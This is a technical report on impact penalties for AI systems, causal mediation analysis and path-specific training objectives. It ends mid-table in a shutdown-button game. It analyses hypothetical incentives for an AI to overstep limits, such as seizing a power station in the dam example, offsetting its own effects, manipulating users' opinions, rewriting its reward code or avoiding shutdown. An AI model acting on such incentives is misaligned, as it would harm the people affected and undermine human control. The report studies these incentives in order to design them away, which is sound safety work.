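# Exempting effects that flow through a threat from an AI's impact penalty

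## Why an impact penalty obstructs an AI meant to prevent a catastrophe

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score in proportion to how much the AI changes the world. Designers use it because nobody can list everything that a capable AI should leave alone. An AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill the patient along with the tumour. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from cases like these and proposes penalizing large changes of any kind, rather than adding a prohibition each time someone thinks of a new disaster.

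Some of the things people might most want from a powerful AI, such as deflecting an asteroid or keeping a dam from bursting over an inhabited valley, are large changes to the world, so an impact penalty applies to them too. One proposed fix would exempt whatever follows from neutralising the threat and keep the penalty on everything else. Stating that proposal precisely requires a way to trace which effects come from which causes, and causal graphs provide one.

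### The score and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's score as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the penalty, and μ is a weight that sets how much the penalty matters relative to the task. The task score has an upper limit, and the task is chosen so that the AI can easily get close to it. R has no upper limit, so no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

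An impact penalty measures change against a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never switches on. They imagine the start signal travelling down a wire and through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI could really stay off and one can ask how likely various outcomes would be if it did. In one version of the penalty R, designers describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference, across all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. They hope that no machine could gain great power without disturbing at least some of these variables.

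*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the penalty into two choices: the baseline, and the measure of how far the world has moved from it. Using the world's starting state as the baseline can give an agent a reason to stop events it didn't cause. In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for any irreversible departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. The main attraction of a do-nothing baseline, which compares the world with one in which the agent does nothing, is that it removes this reason, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

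An impact penalty that compares the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing can lead to offsetting, in which the AI undoes the consequences of its own action to bring the world back towards that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps losing points while the vase survives. Its best plan is to lift the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 article for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a grimmer example in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

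Offsetting is sometimes desirable, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it. Some designers compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, from the agent's current situation. That removes the incentive to put the first vase back on the belt, but also the incentive to close the door. Lindner and colleagues argue that the AI should be free to undo the effects of the steps it took to complete the task, but not the effects of completing it. The exemption for neutralised threats depends on much the same distinction.

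### When doing nothing means disaster

Lindner and colleagues point out that the do-nothing world need not be as harmless as it has been so far. If an AI is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. An AI whose job is to prevent a catastrophe is in this position by definition, because the catastrophe happens if it does nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that could deflect it if someone aimed it correctly. They write that a single low-impact AI would not provide the correct aim. Stuart Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact* (2015) explains that saving the planet with certainty "is not reduced impact". By its own standard, the penalty is working correctly, because the world with the AI would be very different from the world without it.

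One response is to raise the reward for the task. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this for ordinary cases. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs, but the small amount of time saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Lowering μ, the weight on the penalty, has the same effect as raising the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they do not think this is safe. The designers might take a million small steps during which nothing happens, and the next one might carry the AI past useful behaviour and into dangerous behaviour. Some tasks may have no useful setting of μ, since people would notice that the AI had acted, talk about it and change their plans, all of which counts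 as impact.

In *Open problems in negative side effect minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue more broadly that none of three well-known penalties distinguishes good high-impact acts from bad ones. Their example of a good one is that an AI protecting humanity might have to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, to stop someone else from building a hostile AI. Designers can get around the penalty for an act they foresee by rewarding it directly, but they cannot do this for every act an emergency might require.

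If the designers know what disaster threatens, they can overcome the obstruction by giving the AI a high task score for averting it. But a baseline in which the disaster happens also distorts the AI's choice among ways to avert it, and a high task score doesn't correct that distortion.

### A dam, a power station and a causal graph

One invented example, this report's own, will serve from here on. A dam above a valley will fail unless an AI repairs it. Below the dam stands a power station that the local council controls. While it is repairing the dam, the AI could also seize the station, which the repair does not require. Let A be the plan that the AI chooses. Then:

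- D = 1 if the dam holds, and 0 if it fails.
- K = 1 if the AI seizes the station, and 0 if it does not.
- H = 1000·D is the number of households in the valley afterwards.
- C = D·(1 − K) is the council's control of the station. The council has control (C = 1) only if the dam holds and the AI has not seized the station. If the dam fails, the flood wrecks the station and there is nothing left to control.

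The arrows below run from each cause to its direct effects.

```
A ─────────→ D ─────→ H
│            │
│            ↓
└───→ K ───→ C
```

The graph and the rules form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from its direct causes and some chance input. In lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024), the rule for a variable Xᵢ is Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", and Uᵢ for chance (this U is unrelated to the AI's score). In the dam example, the parents of C are D and K. Chance plays no part, since the dam certainly fails if the AI does nothing and certainly holds if the AI repairs it. A more realistic model would give D a chance input for rainfall. In *Causality*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues describe causal models of this kind as the foundation of their work on safe AI.

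With a model like this, we can answer questions that we can't answer from a table of past observations. The Edinburgh slides separate three kinds of question, called seeing (what can I infer about a disease from a symptom?), doing (if I take an aspirin, will my headache go?) and imagining (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?).

Someone who sees a thousand households in the valley has good evidence that the dam held. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. To work out the result, one replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule as it was. Under do(D = 1), the dam is made to hold, and H becomes 1000. Under do(H = 1000), someone keeps a thousand households in the valley by force. This does not affect the dam, because no arrow runs from H back to D, and the households' presence is then no evidence that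 the dam is sound.

Imagining concerns counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in this very case if one thing had been different. For example, if the AI repaired the dam and the dam held, one can ask whether it would have held anyway. To answer, one first uses what actually happened to work out the chance inputs, such as how much rain fell. One then keeps those inputs fixed, changes the AI's plan to "do nothing", and recomputes everything downstream. A comparison with a do-nothing baseline can likewise compare the actual world with the same world recomputed without the AI's action. The dam example has no chance inputs, so the first step drops out, and recomputing only requires putting numbers into the rules above.

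### How the plain penalty scores the dam

The baseline is doing nothing, which gives H = 0 and C = 0. Let R be 1 point for every 100 households by which H differs from the baseline, plus 5 points if C differs from it.

| Plan | D | K | H | C | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize the station only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the dam | 1 | 0 | 1000 | 1 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
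| Repair the dam and seize the station | 1 | 1 | 1000 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Saving the valley adds 10 points to the plain penalty however the AI does it, which discourages the AI from preventing the flood. A worse problem is that the AI gets another 5 points if it repairs the dam and leaves the station alone, because the council then runs a station that the flood would have destroyed. If the AI takes the station for itself, it avoids those 5 points, because the council ends up without the station, just as it would have after the flood. The total penalty is therefore 10 points if the AI seizes the station and 15 if it doesn't.

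Adjusting μ does not help. Suppose the AI earns a task score of T if the dam holds and nothing otherwise. Repairing the dam gives U = T − 15μ, and repairing it while seizing the station gives U = T − 10μ. The second is larger by 5μ, so the plain repair is not the best plan at any positive μ. At μ = 0 there is no penalty, and the two repairs tie. If μ is above T/10, the AI does better by letting the valley flood. If μ is positive but below T/10, it saves the valley and takes the station. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that the useful range of μ might be very narrow or missing, and in this example it is missing. Raising T only widens the range of μ in which the AI seizes the station.

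The penalty goes wrong because of the threat. If the same valley had a sound dam, D would be 1 whatever the AI did, and the baseline would be H = 1000 and C = 1. The AI would receive no penalty for leaving the station alone and a 5-point penalty for seizing it, which is how an impact penalty should work. When the dam is about to fail, the flood already takes the station from the council in the baseline, so the penalty doesn't count the seizure as a loss of control. The seizure is also a form of offsetting, because repairing the dam would let the council keep its station, and cancelling that consequence brings the world closer to the flooded one.

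A commenter on *High impact from low impact* noticed the same kind of masking in the asteroid case. Armstrong's design has the AI reason as if the asteroid will still hit. The commenter warned that such an AI might choose options with terrible long-term consequences that the impact would have wiped out, such as a Ponzi scheme marketed only to people who would not want their money back before the asteroid arrived. Schimpf and Fluri describe a more extreme form. The future tasks penalty, one of those they studied, gives the agent a bonus for keeping tasks achievable that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. If a hostile AI destroys the Earth in the do-nothing world, no tasks are achievable there, so the bonus is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent goes back to pursuing its original and possibly unsafe goal. They offer this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments on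 it, though the reasoning is straightforward if the algorithm works as they describe.

A measure of deviation that counts only losses would remove the obstruction, but it would not discourage the AI from seizing the station. The rule for R above treats a gain of a thousand households exactly like a loss of a thousand, which seems perverse. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts only the states of the world that have become harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline. Applying that idea to the dam means penalizing only falls in H and C. Repairing the dam then incurs no penalty, but neither does repairing it and seizing the station, because C was already 0 in the baseline and cannot fall any further. The AI no longer has a reason to prefer the seizure, but it has no reason to avoid it either. Schimpf and Fluri conclude something similar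 about relative reachability in general: some versions would allow beneficial high-impact acts, but those versions cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

### The proposal to exempt what follows from success

Yudkowsky's Arbital article raises the idea of an exemption while discussing which consequences an AI should be allowed to have. Its running example is an instruction to paint all cars pink. A companion page, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), describes the challenge as building an AI that can do this without turning everything within its reach into pink-painted cars. Even an AI that stops at the cars will have further effects. People will notice that their cars are pink, and whoever gave the order presumably wanted some benefit from it. Nobody wants the AI to interfere with people's eyesight to keep them from noticing.

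The same point applies with much more force to what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, which here means an action by an AI that greatly improves humanity's chances of surviving the arrival of more dangerous AIs. If the act succeeds, it keeps whole galaxies from being turned into paperclips, which is a vast impact by any measure. Arbital maintains that this impact should not count against the AI, and describes what could happen if it did. The penalty might reach its ceiling, after which further changes of any kind would add nothing to it. The AI might carry out the act in whatever way made it least likely to work. Or it might succeed and then raise the probability of disaster back to where it was, much as the agent in the simulation puts the vase back on the belt.

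The article therefore considers a fix in which the penalty exempts any further effects of the AI accomplishing its task. In the dam example, the thousand households would no longer count toward the penalty, since they are there because the dam held.

Yudkowsky then argues that the patch allows too much. Suppose the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines. The cars are now pink, as the task required, but the machines keep replicating and consume whatever is nearby. The replication and the owners' surprise both follow from the cars being painted this way, so an exemption for everything downstream covers both. People would call the surprise acceptable and the replication terrible, but the attraction of an impact penalty was that designers would not have to teach the AI which effects are terrible. An exemption that works only if the AI already knows this defeats the purpose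 of the penalty. The exemption therefore needs a way to separate the two effects without appealing to values. Yudkowsky does not claim to have one, though he tentatively suggests a comparison with most other ways of doing the task.

Not everyone accepts that the boundary has to be free of values. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, one commenter proposes an agent that avoids any change it predicts a human would call problematic. Such an agent could use the size of a change as one clue, and so should do at least as well as an agent with a hand-written impact measure. Yudkowsky replies that the first powerful systems may be too limited to be relied on to learn that much, and that a rule people understand is less likely to fail in a strange case that training didn't cover. This disagreement over how far to trust learned judgement affects how to define the exemption. Someone who sides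 with the commenter could let a learned judge decide which consequences of a rescue to excuse, while someone who sides with Yudkowsky would have to base most of that decision on the structure of the situation.

Causal graphs are a natural place to look for such structure. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues suggested that when a task consists of reaching a definite goal state, and a causal graph of the environment is available, the task's consequences can be identified as the causal children of the goal. They left open what to do about tasks with no clear goal state. They wanted a baseline that stops an AI from undoing the task's consequences but leaves it free to undo its other effects. Exempting those consequences from the penalty would be a different use of the same causal information.

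In the dam example, the goal is D = 1, and its children are H and C. The households (H) cause no difficulty, because only the dam affects them. Council control (C) is harder, because it has two parents. If the AI may change C without penalty, it can seize the station without being penalized for the loss of council control. If every change in C still counts against the flooded baseline, the 5 points that made the seizure worthwhile return. The exemption therefore has to cover changes that reach C through the dam but not those that reach it through the seizure.

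## How to measure the effect carried by one causal route

An impact penalty with an exemption has to count some of the AI's effects on the power station and excuse others, depending on the route by which they arise. Medical statisticians have exact tools for a similar job. For example, a drug might fight a disease chemically but also have side effects that lead some patients to miss doses. A doctor might want to know how much the drug does through its chemistry and how much through the missed doses.

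### Four effects of one drug

Let X = 1 if the doctor prescribes the new drug and 0 if the old one. Let M = 1 if the patient takes the pills faithfully and 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. M is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal route between an action and an outcome. The chemical route is X → Y, and the adherence route is X → M → Y.

| | Share of patients who take it faithfully | Recovery if they do | Recovery if they miss doses |
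|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| New drug | 50% | 90% | 40% |

The new drug raises the recovery rate by 40 points for faithful patients but only 10 for the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means the size of one cause's effect depends on the level of another. We assume for now that faithful patients do not differ from the others in any other way that affects recovery.

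M(x) is the adherence a patient would have on drug x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome on drug x with adherence m. These expressions can be nested, so Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if a patient received the new drug but took it exactly as faithfully as they would have taken the old one. E is the average over patients. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl used such expressions to define four effects.

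The total effect is the whole difference that the new drug makes, with adherence changing as it naturally would:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Of 100 patients on the new drug, 50 take it faithfully and 50 miss doses. In the first group 45 recover, and in the second 20 do, so 45 + 20 = 65 recover. On the old drug, 40 + 6 = 46 recover. The total effect of switching to the new drug is 19 extra recoveries per 100 patients.

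The controlled direct effect is the difference the drug makes when someone fixes every patient's adherence at the same level m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The controlled direct effect is 40 recoveries per 100 if a nurse supervises every dose, and 10 per 100 if everyone misses doses. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing M blocks the adherence route, but the arrow X → Y has no variable on it that could be fixed to block the chemical route.

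The natural direct effect changes the drug and leaves each patient's adherence as it would have been on the old one:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

With 80 faithful patients and 20 others, the new drug would cure 72 + 8 = 80, so the natural direct effect is 80 − 46 = 34. A manufacturer hoping to remove the side effects would want this number. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. If the manufacturer eliminates the headaches, patients will still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so a trial that fixes one dose of aspirin for everyone doesn't predict how the improved drug will perform. The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not. This happens if a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works only with aspirin.

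The natural indirect effect keeps the patient on the old drug and changes adherence to what it would have been on the new one:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

With only 50 faithful patients, the old drug would cure 25 + 15 = 40, so the natural indirect effect is 40 − 46 = −6.

The direct and indirect effects come to 34 − 6 = 28, yet the total effect is 19. The other 9 recoveries disappear because of the interaction. The new drug leads 30 more patients in every 100 to miss doses. Missing doses of the old drug lowers a patient's chance of recovery by 20 points, which costs 6 recoveries, and that is the loss the natural indirect effect measures. Missing doses of the new drug lowers it by 50 points, which costs 15. The equation that always holds is

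TE = NDE − NIEᵣ

where NIEᵣ is the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch, from the new drug to the old. Here NIEᵣ is 80 − 65 = 15, and 34 − 15 = 19. In a linear model, where the effects of different causes simply add up, reversing the switch only flips the sign, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

The question "how much of the effect is due to the mediator?" can have two correct answers. Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* describes a training programme that raises a pass rate by 46 points, partly because students do more homework. The extra homework without the programme would have raised it by only 3.5 points, or about 7% of the gain. But the programme without the extra homework would have raised it by 32 points, so about 30% of the gain depended on the homework. An impact penalty that exempts one route and counts another will have to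 either exempt or count the effects of interactions like this.

### Pearl's definition for any set of routes

Real drugs have more than two routes. Suppose the new drug also causes nausea, N, in some patients. The causal graph then has six arrows:

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| X → Y | The drug acts chemically on the disease |
| X → N | The drug changes who feels nauseous |
| N → M | Nauseous patients miss doses |
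| X → M | The new drug has a more complicated schedule, which makes doses easier to forget |
| M → Y | Missed doses lower the chance of recovery |
| N → Y | Nauseous patients bring up some of the pills they do take |

A doctor who wants only the effect along X → N → M → Y, the harm that nausea does by making patients miss doses, can't get it by holding variables still, because N and M both have to change. Pearl's solution is to switch individual arrows on and off. A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen routes in the causal graph, and one computes it as follows:

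1. Choose the arrows that make up the route. Together they form a subgraph, g.
2. Work out every variable under the default action, here the old drug, and write the values down.
3. Change the rule for each variable so that it receives the new value of a parent only if a chosen arrow connects them. Along every other arrow it receives the parent's default value.
4. Set the action to its new value, compute the outcome with the changed rules, and subtract the default outcome.

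In symbols, the third step replaces each rule Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ) with

Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ(g), Paᵢ*(ḡ), Uᵢ)

Paᵢ(g) are the parents whose arrows into Xᵢ belong to g, and Paᵢ*(ḡ) are the default values of the other parents. The chance inputs Uᵢ stay the same throughout.

Suppose a patient feels nauseous only on the new drug and, on the old drug's schedule, takes every pill unless nauseous. Let Y now be this patient's chance of recovery. On the old drug without nausea, Y is 50% if the patient takes every pill and 30% if the patient misses doses. With nausea, these chances are 40% and 30%. By default the patient has no nausea and takes every pill, so Y is 50%. Now let the new drug act along X → N → M → Y only. N is computed with the new drug, so the patient feels nauseous. M is computed with that nausea but the old schedule, so the patient misses doses. Y is computed with the missed doses, but with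 the old drug's chemistry and the default value of N, which is no nausea. Y is therefore 30%, and the path-specific effect is a loss of 20 points.

The natural effects are the simplest cases of this procedure. In the graph without nausea, choosing only the arrow X → Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing X → M and M → Y gives the natural indirect effect.

The calculation treats the patient as nauseous when working out M and as not nauseous when working out Y. This is a problem when researchers have to learn the rules from patients, but not when all the rules are known, as they are for the dam.

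### What experiments can recover

A trial that assigns drugs at random measures the total effect. If researchers can also assign adherence at random, they can measure the controlled direct effect, because they can impose the conditions for Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) on separate groups of patients.

The natural direct effect includes the term Y(1, M(0)), an outcome that no ordinary trial produces. When a patient receives the new drug, we can observe how faithfully they take it, but not how faithfully they would have taken the old one. Testing the same patient on both drugs might reveal this, but Pearl points out that such repeat tests are rarely feasible.

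One can still estimate the natural direct effect by taking the controlled direct effect at each level of adherence and weighting it by how common that level is on the old drug:

NDE = Σₘ CDE(m) · P(M(0) = m) = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34

Pearl proves that this works if Y(x, m) is independent of M(0), at least among patients who are alike in certain measured traits that the treatment doesn't affect. Among those patients, how faithfully someone would take the old drug must not help predict how they would fare on the new one. The assumption involves two situations that can't both occur, since the same patient cannot be on both drugs at once. It holds in any structural causal model whose random inputs are all independent, but that independence must itself be assumed.

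The estimate can go badly wrong if the assumption fails. Suppose that the 20 patients in every 100 who would neglect the old drug would also never recover on the new drug if they missed doses. The 40 in 100 who can recover on the new drug despite missing doses would then all belong to the other 80. Trials could still produce every figure in the first table. But if each patient took the new drug as faithfully as they would have taken the old one, 72 in 100 would recover instead of the estimated 80, and the natural direct effect would be 26 instead of 34. In his 2014 article, Pearl says that no experimental design can guarantee the assumption. It must already hold in the population. The controlled direct effect doesn't need this assumption because M(0) does not appear in its definition.

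Some statisticians would rather avoid quantities that no experiment could check, and one way to do so is to split the treatment into parts. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) gives the example of smoking, which exposes people to both nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine, so researchers could in principle test the two separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation without cross-world counterfactuals, so that future randomised trials can test its claims. It also proves that this approach and the nested one remain closely linked in structural models unless the graph contains a recanting witness.

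### The recanting witness

A recanting witness is a variable with one route to the outcome inside the chosen set and another outside it. It can prevent experiments from recovering a path-specific effect even when all the chance inputs are independent. Pearl had noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects were out of reach in this way, and left it as an open problem to say which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, solved it. Their criterion concerns a variable R, other than the action itself, for which three things are true:

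- The chosen subgraph contains a directed path from the action to R.
- The chosen subgraph contains a directed path from R to the outcome.
- The full graph contains another directed path from R to the outcome that is not in the chosen subgraph.

If such an R exists, no collection of experiments can determine the effect without further assumptions. Experiments are enough when there is no such R and the chance inputs are independent. The name compares R to a witness who changes their story, because R behaves along one path as if the action had been taken and along the other as if it had not.

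In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which applies these ideas to training AI agents, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) state the theorem the wrong way round, writing that experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. This looks like a slip, since they go on to name a recanting witness in their own graph as an example. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) agrees with the original that the effect is identifiable when there is no recanting witness.

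Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, but the question includes only the direct path. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, and experiments can't answer the question. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers in their causal graph.

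In the nausea example, N is a recanting witness for the route X → N → M → Y, because N also affects Y directly. Suppose half of all patients feel nauseous on each drug. The same people might feel nauseous on both, so switching drugs would change nobody's nausea. Or half the patients might feel nauseous only on the old drug and the other half only on the new one, so switching would change everybody's. A trial that gives each patient one drug will produce the same figures in both cases, and so will a trial that also controls nausea or adherence directly.

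The path-specific effect still differs between the two cases. If switching changes nobody's nausea, the effect is zero. If switching changes everybody's, patients who feel nauseous only on the old drug gain 10 points (30% becomes 40%), because they now take their pills faithfully but still vomit some of them. Patients who feel nauseous only on the new drug lose 20 points (50% becomes 30%). The average change is a loss of 5 points. To choose between zero and minus 5, researchers would need to know whether the same people feel nauseous on both drugs. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem in much the same way, by constructing two models that give the same results for every experiment but different values for the effect.

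The answer would be the same in both cases if taking doses faithfully helped nauseous patients as much as everyone else. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, in which path-specific effects can be identified despite a recanting witness.

Often only some of the routes are affected. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a graph with the same shape as the one for nausea, which has four routes from the drug to recovery. Standard assumptions are enough to recover the effects along X → Y and X → M → Y, but the two routes through N need stronger ones. Researchers can therefore choose a narrower question. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines an effect that, for this drug, would be the one along X → M → Y alone:

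E[Y(0, N(0), M(1, N(0)))] − E[Y(0, N(0), M(0, N(0)))]

Nausea has its old-drug value, N(0), everywhere in this formula, so it never has to take two values at once. The formula still depends on an assumption about independence across counterfactual worlds. It also leaves out all the harm that nausea does, which may be what the doctor wanted to measure.

### Choosing treatments by one route

Nabi and colleagues go beyond measuring a path-specific effect and choose treatments to maximise one. They study antiretroviral drugs for HIV, which can fail because the chemistry doesn't work or because patients, often put off by toxic side effects, don't take them. A policy f is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient on the basis of the patient's recorded characteristics W. In the simplest case, with one decision, they look for the policy that maximises

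E[Y(f(W), M(a′, W), W)]

The drug acts chemically as the policy's choice, but adherence is what it would have been on a fixed reference treatment, a′. If the assumptions hold, one can compute this from patient records:

Σ p(Y | f(W), M, W) · p(M | a′, W) · p(W)

The first factor comes from patients who received the drug the policy recommends, and the second from patients who received the reference drug. Summing over patient characteristics and levels of adherence gives the distribution of outcomes. The aim is to maximise the mean of this distribution.

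The data came from a treatment programme in Nigeria that had enrolled more than 50,000 HIV patients, none of whom had taken antiretroviral drugs before. Their records included CD4 counts (a measure of immune health), viral loads, signs of toxicity, and adherence, measured as the share of days on which a patient had a supply of the drug. The main analysis covered two treatment decisions in the first year and held toxicity and adherence at reference levels. Only one of the study's four estimation methods is limited to a single time step, though Farquhar and colleagues describe the study itself as having that limit.

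The assumptions are demanding. The causal graph has to be right, and every relevant treatment has to occur among every kind of patient. Unrecorded factors may influence a patient's initial health and later outcomes, but they must not influence treatment or adherence. Poverty could easily violate that condition, since it might make patients both sicker and less able to collect their pills. The statistical models also have to be correct, although one estimator for a single decision needs only two of its three models to be correct.

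Q-learning, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, gave the path-specific policy an estimated average log CD4 count of 7.34 after a year. The estimate was 6.89 for a policy that maximised the total effect, and the treatments patients actually received gave 5.64. These results are weak evidence for Nabi and colleagues' suggestion that targeting the direct effect leads to better outcomes. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (6.10 to 7.55 for the path-specific policy and 5.82 to 7.12 for the total-effect policy), and another of the four methods ranked the two policies the other way round. If the logarithms are natural, 7.34 corresponds to a count of about 1,540, slightly above the normal range of 500 to 1,500 that the paper gives, while 5.64 corresponds to about 280. Such a large improvement in one year is hard to believe, and the statistical models probably account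 for much of it.

The evidence is clearer that the choice of route can change the treatment. In a simpler analysis with one decision, the researchers divided the drugs into two groups and looked for the best CD4 threshold for choosing between them. The threshold was 550 when they maximised the direct effect and 250 when they maximised the total effect. For patients between those values, the recommendation depends on whether the analysis counts effects through toxicity and adherence.

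Such a policy can also make patients worse off if the route it ignores still affects them. In the first drug example, suppose that only 10% of patients, instead of 50%, take the new drug faithfully. The new drug then cures 45 in 100, fewer than the 46 the old drug cures. The natural direct effect is still 34, because it is calculated with the old drug's adherence rate, so a policy that maximises it still prescribes the new drug. That makes sense only if the clinic can raise adherence to the old drug's level.

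Letting the treatment depend on the patient can make effects harder to identify. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives a graph in which researchers can recover a path-specific outcome for a fixed treatment but not for a policy that responds to patients' characteristics. The subject still seems specialised. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) covers many ways of learning policies with causal models, but its roadmap lists no section on path-specific effects. In medical statistics, *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) extends personalised treatment rules to particular causal routes. It warns that sequential ignorability, the usual assumption that treatment and then the mediator are as good as random after accounting for measured traits, is not enough to identify path-specific direct and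 indirect effects.

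## How to train an agent to disregard a causal route

Nabi and colleagues chose medical treatments by their effect along one causal route. AI researchers have used the same kind of calculation to train agents that gain nothing from effects along certain routes. For example, a recommendation system that earns a point for each click can get more clicks by choosing posts that suit the user, or by shifting the user's opinions until the user clicks more predictably. Its designers want it to do only the first. They can set up the training so that shifting opinions earns nothing, which avoids having to specify which opinions users ought to hold, as they would if they penalised bad changes of opinion.

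### Which variables an agent has a reason to influence

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and its rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommendation system. A simplified version looks like this:

```
posts ───────────→ clicks (reward)
  │                   ↑
  └───→ opinions ─────┘
```

The choice of posts is the decision, and no rule determines it until the agent adopts a policy. The user's opinions are an ordinary variable. The posts affect these opinions, and the opinions affect clicks.

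An instrumental control incentive is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through a variable X, and the other acts in every other way. Suppose the agent already behaves optimally. If a different choice for the first copy would change its expected reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, every optimal policy must satisfy

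E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d. Here U is the total reward, and U(X(d)) is the reward if X took the value it would have under d while the agent's actual decision governed everything else. The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, like the effect of the drug through missed doses.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward, so the graph is all we need to check whether one is possible. The path posts → opinions → clicks meets this condition, so the recommendation system may have a reason to change the user's opinions. The opinions the user held beforehand don't meet it, because the posts can't change them.

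Without such a path, the agent cannot have the incentive, whatever rules the arrows represent. A path shows only that some set of rules would create the incentive. The actual rules may not, and the test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do.

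The test can also mislead when several parts of a system learn together. In one common design, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will score highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. The actor then behaves as if it were trying to control the world for reward, even though the test shows no such incentive when applied to the actor alone.

The same test helps explain the problem in the dam example. If the AI's score is just T points for a dam that holds, the only path to the score is A → D → score, and the AI has no incentive to control the power station. Subtracting an impact penalty adds other paths, including A → K → C → score, so the AI's reason to seize the station comes entirely from the penalty.

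### Ignoring one channel

Chris Olah suggested an early way to remove such an incentive, and Jessica Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Let A be the AI's action, B the channel it should ignore and C the outcome. In Taylor's example, C is the reward signal and B is the source code that determines it, so an AI that ignores effects through B has no reason to rewrite the code.

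The rule compares two ways of behaving, d and d′, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible actions:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

Each alternative behaviour d′ is scored by the outcome C it would produce if the channel B kept the value that behaviour d would give it. Behaviour d is optimal if no alternative scores higher than d. B has the same value for d and every alternative, so the AI never counts a change in B as a gain.

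The post tries this on a game in which the AI can make paperclips and humans can press a shutdown button. The AI has four possible actions:

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The AI presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | The humans press it | 10 | 0 |
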